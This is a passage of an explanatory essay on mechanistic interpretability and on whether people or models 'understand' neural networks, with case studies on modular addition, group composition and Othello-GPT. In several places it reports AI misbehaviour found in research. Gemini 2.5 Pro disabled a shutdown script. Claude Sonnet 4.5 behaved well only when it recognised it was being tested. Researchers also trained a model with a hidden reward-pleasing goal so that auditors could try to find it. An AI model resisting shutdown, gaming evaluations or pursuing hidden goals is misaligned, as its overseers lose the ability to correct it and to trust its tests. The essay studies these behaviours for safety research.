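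An orderly mechanism can still be flawed. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets.

The team estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the models larger without adding non-zero weights improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but keeping circuits small beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights remained unsolved. The method currently gives researchers small, legible models to learn from but doesn't make the most capable models legible.

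The 16-fold difference also suggests that ordinary networks use more parts than they need for each task, since removing connections during training shrank the circuits so much. This can be true even if networks are already clean, because a neuron may have one clear job in a task that takes hundreds of neurons.

### Whether understanding needs order

Some theories define understanding partly in terms of order. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression", and many computer scientists agree. In 2018, Daniel Wilkenfeld developed the idea into a philosophical account, in which a person understands something to the extent that they have a representation of it that they can use to produce useful information from a shorter description. By definition, a bag of heuristics would then be a poor sort of understanding.

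Queloz and Beckmann think this gets the relation slightly wrong, because it matters which structure a compression depends on. Kepler compressed Brahe's observations into three laws by capturing regularities in the motion of the planets. A stenographer could also have compressed them by rewriting the catalogue in shorthand, but the shorthand would capture only regularities in the notation. Unlike Kepler's laws, it wouldn't teach the stenographer anything about the planets or help anyone predict where Venus will be.

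The shortest set of principles also isn't always the best one to think with. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" with a single operation, which is true unless both of its inputs are true. This shortens the list of basic operations to one (lowering *L*(*M*) in the earlier formula) but makes ordinary statements much longer (raising *L*(*D* | *M*)). For example, "*A* or *B*" becomes "not both (not both *A* and *A*) and (not both *B* and *B*)".

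For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding a subject means having a mental model that captures how its parts are related. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and one doesn't need to store what one can predict. Compression therefore comes with understanding as a by-product. A defender of Wilkenfeld could reply that his account already requires useful information, which the shorthand doesn't add. That reply narrows the gap between the two views, but it relies on the compression's usefulness rather than its length.

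Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people want so few principles. Part of the reason is limited memory, since people have to hold a model in their heads and use it easily, but memory alone would allow a good deal of clutter. The stronger reason is that people need to know whom to trust and to learn from each other. A few general principles let experts show what they understand in a short conversation and let teachers pass the subject on.

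If training rewards only correct predictions, we should expect a neural network to develop what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Human skill can be similar. A chess grandmaster may judge a position, or a physicist catch a ball, without relying on principles they could state, yet few people would deny that the grandmaster understands chess.

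Order therefore matters differently to the two questions. People who study a network do have to remember their explanation, check each other's work and teach it, so even an accurate explanation gives them little understanding if no one can hold it in mind. How much order they need is disputed. Prasetya argues that neural networks are hard to explain in Kitcher's sense, because each trained network needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet reply that a derivation can be less unifying than Newtonian mechanics and still explain something. They are right about single cases, since the route from Dallas through Texas explains one answer well whether or not it resembles any other circuit.

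The requirement is weaker for understanding by the model. A system that has to store more for every new case, as LOOK-UP does, has found no regularity, and neither Freeborn nor Queloz and Beckmann would credit it with understanding. But a network that has found some regularity can understand arithmetic to some degree, even if it uses a hundred rules where a mathematician would use two.

The extra rules still make the network harder to vouch for. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part doesn't support the others. If a network adds by a single method, a correct answer to one sum is evidence that it will get others right. But if it uses separate rules for separate ranges, a thousand correct answers below 200 are little evidence that it will get sums above 500 right, so someone has to test those too.

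## How to test whether people can predict and control the model with the explanation

An explanation can meet all four criteria and still leave its reader without understanding, because the criteria don't test what the reader can do with it. The rules of chess are accurate, fit on a page and cover every possible game, yet someone who has just learned them can't tell who is winning. Similarly, an explanation of a language model might consist of a few general principles, but nobody could apply them in their head if doing so for one sentence meant adding up the contributions of 12,800 neurons.

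Readers may also be unable to use a short explanation to predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. For example, "The model reaches 'Austin' through its Texas features" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it what the model would output if the prompt mentioned that this Dallas was the small city in Georgia.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that people can use to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. This definition suggests four tests of whether an explanation has given someone understanding. Researchers can ask the person to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, predict the effect of an intervention, repair a fault, or find a property that someone else has planted in the model.

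Each test needs a comparison with people who haven't seen the explanation, because general knowledge often goes a long way. The quantity to measure is

uplift = score with the explanation − score without it

If readers of an explanation predict 80% of a model's answers and other people predict 78%, the explanation has contributed two percentage points.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind that used AI agents as the readers. The researchers first collected puzzling behaviours, mostly from ordinary conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused most of the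 errors.

The researchers then showed an agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. They counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. Renaming the parameters, for example, moved the rate by 83 points.

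Some agents could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. One tool listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder described activations in words, and an activation oracle answered questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and agents from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools.

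The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For changes that had an effect, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions gave a cause in only 0.6% of cases, so they could be accurate without answering the what-if question. Some outputs helped the agents, but others cancelled out the gains by misleading them or missing what mattered.

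The agents were not allowed to intervene on the model, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about explanations that come from interventions, such as circuits. No one knows how high a perfect reader could have scored, or whether people would have used the tools better.

An explanation can even make predictions worse. Karvonen's team also trained models to explain their own behaviour, then had other models use the explanations to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Test participants should therefore resemble the people who will use the explanation.

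### Predicting interventions and repairing faults

A correct prediction is better evidence of understanding if people without the explanation would have got it wrong. Anyone who hears that researchers have replaced Texas with California inside a model might guess that it will answer "Sacramento". By contrast, researchers at OpenAI used a circuit in one of their sparse models to predict that the model, which handles short lists well, would close too few brackets after a long one. Few people would guess that without seeing the circuit. To test predictions about interventions, researchers could give readers a list of components, only some of which matter, and ask them to predict the effect of ablating each one.

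Kästner and Crook give an example of a strange error that people can predict if they know about a model's internals. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Someone who knows about these neurons can predict how other labels will affect CLIP's classification of other objects. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

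An explanation of a model's fault should let people predict what will fix it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that was going to shut down before the model could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

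People can sometimes pass a repair test without looking at the model's activations or knowing anything about its internals. A repair can also work by luck, as restarting a computer often does. To rule out luck, the person should say in advance which repair will work and which similar one won't, and then check that the rest of the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Finding a planted goal

Researchers seldom know the true cause of a natural fault, so they can more easily check whether someone has found the cause when they planted the fault themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever would supposedly earn high ratings from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, the model was trained on the claim that reward models rate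 recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

Four teams that didn't know about this goal then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not discover the goal.

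This is a direct test of whether people can find out what drives a model, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The unsuccessful team had neither the training data nor the weights, and searching that data by meaning was an effective way to find the goal. A fairer comparison would give every team the data but only some of them the tools.

Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret. Auditors could find the word by looking for concepts that were active when the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this works because narrow training leaves anomalous content in the activations. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, such as the names of parameters. The relevant concept would then be active anyway, and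 the auditor has to work out whether it caused the behaviour. This may be why similar tools helped in earlier auditing exercises but not in Karvonen and colleagues' test.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Explanations also have to be tested against methods that explain nothing. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts to the language model Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe trained on the model's activations, and the other could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

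They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A probe scored 1 if it rated every harmful prompt above every harmless one, while random ratings would score about 0.5.

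The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Reconstruction error was part of the problem, since even a linear probe did worse on the new prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

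The features helped the team check the data. One of the features that best separated the original harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed several such differences in formatting, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that features could reveal faults in datasets, but that simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results.

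The comparison doesn't show that the features misdescribe the model, because harmful intent may not correspond to any small set of the model's concepts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would make a poor detector. The linear probe helps with a practical goal, but its success doesn't explain how the model recognises harm, and Sharkey and colleagues' definition also requires knowledge of mechanisms.

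### From complete explanation to useful tools

After these results, the DeepMind team deprioritised sparse autoencoders. By December 2025 it had also stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting from a practical problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. They think they would have made faster progress in 2024 if they had tested autoencoders on such tasks instead of trying to reduce reconstruction error. Nanda, one of the field's founders, told Robert Wiblin of the podcast and careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

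Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple direction.

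Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim to understand a network fully by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour and find out why the model acted as it did.

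Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. Tools for this include the natural-language autoencoder and Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activity into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

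Natural-language descriptions of activations are easy to read but hard to check. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique published online in 2026, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the translating model can make things up. Karvonen and colleagues question how much the descriptions contribute. They looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

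According to the same critique, the new approach favours whatever beats simple methods on a measurable task, and research that only produces understanding won't survive. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding, since researchers can derive a prediction from their explanation and see if it comes true. This is a good answer if the prediction is hard to make without the explanation, but few of the published successes include a comparison with predictions made without it.

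### The case against mechanistic explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that no amount of effort is likely to produce an explanation that is both detailed and short enough to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, more than a billion times the size of a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could explain the decisions of programs that detect pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long ago.

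They also argue that compression loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A short explanation describes what usually happens, but much of a model's size may be there to handle situations that no simple rule covers. Third, they cite the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

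The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because an explanation doesn't have to replace the thing it explains. A paragraph on natural selection can explain why beetles are well adapted to their surroundings without telling anyone how to build one. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur within a network, so there are far fewer different things to explain than parameters. They also argue that researchers can automate some of the work, and that a fairly abstract description is enough for some purposes. Another of their replies is that researchers have advantages over neuroscientists, since they know every weight in a network and can carry out any intervention they like. Findings may also transfer from one model to another, according to Kästner and Crook, though the indirect-object circuit seems to do so only within a family of models.

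These replies don't remove the worry about unusual cases, because an account that covers 99% of a model's behaviour can be illuminating and still give no warning of the failure that matters. Most defenders now accept a version of this point. In a companion post on how interpretability can help, Google DeepMind says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". Its researchers therefore hope to gather evidence about particular incidents, such as whether a model that introduced a security flaw was scheming or merely confused, rather than to prove that a model is safe. An explanation of one incident can be short, and investigators can test it by changing the prompt or the activations and seeing whether the behaviour recurs.

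The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying internals from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5, as Lindsey's team did, is much closer to this method than to tracing circuits. The two sides still disagree about whether studying circuits and features is worth the effort. On present evidence, that work has produced few practical results that simpler methods could not match. But even a method that is no better at detecting harmful prompts could be the only way to learn how the model recognises them.

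### When AI does part of the explaining

If people can't follow 12,800 neurons, an AI agent might do it for them. DeepMind's researchers expect agents to do much of the work of interpretability, and Karvonen's pipeline already investigates behaviours for one or two dollars each. Whether people who use such an agent understand the model depends on what they can do with the results.

In the easy case, the agent finds an explanation and a person understands it. Someone who learns that misleading parameter names caused Gemma's error can predict what will happen when the parameters are named "upper" and "lower", and can suggest a fix. The agent is an instrument here, like a telescope in astronomy, and the person is the one who understands the error.

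The harder case is an agent that answers every what-if question correctly but can't put its reasons in a form that anyone can follow. A person and the agent together can predict and control the model. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. One could similarly say that a person who consults the agent understands the model.

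But Otto can read his notebook and use its contents in his own reasoning. Someone who passes on an agent's predictions has none of the abilities on Hills's list, except perhaps repeating an explanation. Kästner and Crook's account of grasping supports the same conclusion, because it requires a person to use the relevant facts about the system in inferences, decisions or further tasks, and the person in the hard case uses only the agent's verdicts.

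No single physicist understands every part of a large particle detector, yet people say that the collaboration understands it, so it may seem unfair to demand more here. But usually someone in the collaboration can explain each part and answer questions about it. If only an AI agent can do this for a model, it seems more accurate to say that the person and the agent together understand the model, or that the agent does. Chen and colleagues' scheme allows for this, because the *S* in "*S* understands *T*" can stand for a person together with a system.

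The distinction matters most when the agent is wrong. A person who understands the explanation may notice that a prediction doesn't follow from it. Without that understanding, they can only compare the agent's predictions with what the model does, which they may not be able to do before a rare failure. The misleading explanations in Karvonen's experiment show that even a capable reader isn't protected if they accept the explanations without checking them.

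### Control without an explanation

People often control things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew it worked, roughly what dose to give and some of the side effects, so they could answer a few what-if questions, but they could not have predicted which other substances would work the same way.

By Woodward's standard, the doctors had a small amount of understanding, since they knew what would happen if they changed one thing. Sharkey and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires knowledge of the mechanism. Control is therefore best treated as evidence of understanding when people used an explanation to predict which intervention would work, and as a separate achievement when they found the intervention by trial and error.

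Lindsey's team was between the two. They had identified a direction related to recognising tests, and they correctly expected that subtracting it would expose behaviour the tests had missed. This showed that the original 0% result was misleading, but it didn't explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test or what else the direction affects. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things, so the 8% figure could be higher or lower than the rate among real users.

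## Three cases judged by all four criteria

An explanation of a network often meets some of the four criteria but not others, so whether it counts as understanding depends on how people combine them. They could require an explanation to meet all four, or they could treat the criteria as matters of degree and let strength on one make up for weakness on another.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its internal states match the numbers they are about and its answer rests on relevant grounds, but its method is a collection of separate rules for ranges and digits. Haiku therefore doesn't understand addition at all if orderliness is necessary for understanding. If orderliness is a matter of degree, Haiku partly understands addition, and does so better than a table of memorised sums.

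Ayonrinde and Jaburi use both approaches to judge explanations. An explanation has to meet all of their validity conditions, such as being falsifiable, before its virtues count. The virtues, which include accuracy and simplicity, come in degrees and can conflict. Suppose one explanation of a network has a faithfulness of 0.95 and includes 300 of the network's parts, a second has 0.85 and includes 12, and a third has 0.80 and includes 40. The third is less faithful and less simple than the second, so nobody should prefer it. The choice between the first two depends on what the explanation is for.

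A similar mixture of minimums and degrees suits the four criteria. Accuracy and reason-basing need a minimum, because simplicity can't compensate for naming the wrong cause. For example, Haiku's own account of carrying the 1 is simpler than the true one, but it doesn't describe how the model added. Understanding by the model also requires some success on new cases, because otherwise LOOK-UP would qualify. Beyond these minimums, all four criteria can be matters of degree. This fits Freeborn's view that a network's understanding ranges from none, if it only memorises its training data, to a high degree, if a compact internal model supports good predictions in many conditions.

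### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with a modulus of 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

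According to their explanation, the network gives each number an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, the method works like this:

1. Represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1).
2. Combine them with the rules for adding angles, cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*. This gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.
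3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The network never has to subtract 12, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same place on the circle.

With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network separates them more clearly by doing the calculation on five circles. Moving from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

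Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced its error by 70%, so they had been slightly hurting its performance.

The network did not start out with this method. It soon got every training example right but failed on new sums, and its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

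The explanation let Nanda and colleagues see what happened before the jump. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training examples without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied more and more on the five frequencies, although its results on new sums hardly changed. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed the network to drop those answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

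A behavioural test at pass 9,000 would therefore have missed a general method that was already largely in place. The method was relevant to new sums, but the network's answers to them did not yet depend on it.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether similar networks add in the same way. It named the method above the clock and reported that some networks use a different one, the pizza. It compared two networks that had learned addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Of the two, only ordinary attention can multiply cosines and sines as step 2 requires.

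The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the line through the centre that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 4 and 9 are on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 1 on a clock. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the circle into narrow slices, which give the method its name.

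This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, but the sums are different. A network that uses this method should be less confident the closer the midpoint is to the centre, so it should be more confident about 11 + 2 than about 10 + 3. A network that uses the clock method should be equally confident about both.

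The network with constant attention showed the pattern expected of the pizza, while the confidence of the network with ordinary attention depended much less on the distance between the numbers. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

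Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one candidate that all the sets share.

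In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks and found that the first-layer neurons respond to midpoints in both types, even in a supposed clock network that Zhong's team had published. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

If that is right, Nanda and colleagues were correct about the circles and the frequencies but wrong about how the network combines two numbers. The newer study used a different modulus and different training settings, so it did not directly re-examine their network. But it shows that an explanation can pass demanding ablation tests while one of its three steps remains in dispute, even for a single-layer network and a fully understood task.

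### Group composition

In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as some single operation in the collection. Turning a clock's hour hand by 10 hours and then by 3 has the same effect as turning it by 1, so modular addition is an example. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. In the experiments on group composition, a small network receives two rearrangements and has to identify the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

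Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. One can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. They proposed that the network turns its two inputs into these matrices, multiplies them, and picks the rearrangement whose matrix matches the result.

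In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. In their explanation, each neuron corresponds to a set of rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If the combined rearrangement is not in the set, the neuron becomes active and makes every rearrangement outside the set more likely. Together, many neurons narrow the candidates to one. This explanation involves no matrix multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the dispute to show why the field needs agreed standards for comparing explanations.

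Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle it with compact proofs. Jaburi co-wrote both papers. They trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. For each network, a program built an idealised version that followed the explanation exactly, and calculated the right answer's lead over the others. It then calculated the most that the real network's departures from the ideal could reduce this lead. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the departures can reduce this by at most 3, the real network must be right, but if they could reduce it by 6, there is no guarantee.

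Directly testing all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements proved that the networks were 100% accurate on average, and took 2.20 seconds per network. The proof from the coset explanation couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, because the possible departures were always larger than the lead. The matrix explanation didn't lead to a useful proof either, since it doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

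Wu and colleagues then found a pattern that both earlier teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices only rearrange them. For one common type of matrix, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Proofs based on this explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

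Many of the failures had a visible cause. In some networks, a vector that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied, and in others some of the pairs were missing. For the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The new explanation also accounts for the earlier findings. If neurons work this way, each one has to be a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai's team observed, and has to treat all members of certain sets alike, as Stander's team observed. It also explains why the networks in Chughtai's results learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The first type needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

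A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove that the coset explanation is false. All the networks treat the members of such sets alike, so the explanation is better described as incomplete. Wu and colleagues also wrote the proof for the coset explanation themselves and acknowledge that they may have made it too pessimistic. But the interventions that Stander's team used to support the explanation were weak evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true, the results still appeared to support it.

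### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, mentioned earlier, learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves. Li and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but has too many possible games to memorise. The board has 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to tell which colour is there now.

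The model's ability carried over to games it had not seen. Li's team removed from the training data every game with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in them.

Li's team needed non-linear probes to read the squares accurately as black, white or empty, with error rates as low as 1.7%. The need for these probes allowed a sceptical reply, which Beckmann and Queloz illustrate with a climate simulation. An expert can find jet streams in the simulation's output even if the program has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams.

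*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) weakened this reply by showing that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were almost perfectly accurate. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn, which it can't do.

Interventions are the better answer to the sceptic, because even a linear probe might detect information the model doesn't use. Li's team changed a disc from black to white in the model's activations, and Nanda's team erased a disc a player had placed. In both cases the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

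Li's team also measured which squares mattered most to the model's top-ranked move. In their published example from a model trained on randomly generated games, the move C7 was legal because it would trap the disc on D6, and D6 was the square that mattered. A model trained on championship games also depended on squares far from the move, which don't affect whether the move is legal but may be relevant to what an expert would play.

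Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares are close together and form a rough grid when plotted in two dimensions. This evidence is less convincing, because Li's team found a weaker version of the grid with probes trained on random data derived from the moves. The probing method may have produced some of the grid, and nobody has shown that the model uses it.

The model relies on the board less consistently towards the end of a game. Nanda's team suggested that when few squares are empty, simple rules of thumb may predict legal moves with less computation than using the full board. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, Lin and colleagues (2024) later found that the model uses many narrow rules throughout the game. One rule updates certain squares only if a player has moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model detect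 patterns that make a specific move legal, or track how long the game has lasted and favour moves common late in the game, such as those at the edge.

More than one model learns the board representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features for the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needed no labelled examples.

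The evidence is therefore strong that probes can read the board and that the model uses it. The evidence also suggests that the model finds legal moves with a patchwork of rules, which researchers have only partly described, rather than with one general procedure for checking lines.

### The verdicts

| Criterion | Modular addition | Group composition | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: of the model | High for the circles and frequencies, disputed for how the numbers combine | High for about half of the networks under the newest explanation | High for the claim that it uses a board, partial for how it computes one |
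| Accuracy: by the model | High | High where researchers can explain the network | High, with errors as low as 1.7% |
| Reason-basing: of the model | High, since removing the cited frequencies ruins the answers | High for the same half | High, since altering the board changes the moves |
| Reason-basing: by the model | High after grokking, low before | High where researchers can explain the network | High for most of the game, lower near the end |
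| Robustness: of the model | Circles recur across networks, but the clock method may not | Low, since the explanation fails for many retrained networks | High for the board, largely untested for the narrow rules |
| Robustness: by the model | High, with nearly all new sums right | High, with all pairs right on average | High for unseen openings, with less reliance on the board late on |
| Orderliness: of the model | High, with three steps that cover every sum | High, with one pattern behind both earlier findings | High for the board, low for the rules |
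| Orderliness: by the model | High | High where researchers can explain the network, unknown elsewhere | Mixed, with an orderly board and disorderly ways of computing it |

Group composition shows most clearly that the two questions need separate answers. All the networks do the task almost perfectly, but researchers can explain only about half of them. The others may represent rearrangements equally well in a way nobody has managed to describe, or they may use a less orderly method.

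Of the three cases, Othello-GPT is the most affected by how the criteria are combined. If it had to meet every criterion fully, its untidy rules and its lapses would disqualify it. If meeting the minimum on each is enough, it understands the state of the board well and the general principle behind legal moves less well. This graded verdict seems to fit the evidence better than a single yes or no.

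The modular-addition network understands its subject about as well as any network that researchers have examined closely. But the subject is tiny, and the network can't explain its method or follow someone else's explanation. It therefore has at most those of the six abilities on Hills's list that involve working out new cases.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use modular addition and Othello-GPT as examples in a hierarchy of what a model can understand. Conceptual understanding means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This feature may also lead the model to related features, just as the concept of a cat involves being a mammal.

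A model has the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, when it connects features in ways that reflect how things happen to be. Some of these connections are fixed during training, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Others change as the model processes its input. The main example is Othello-GPT, which has to update its representation of the board after every move.

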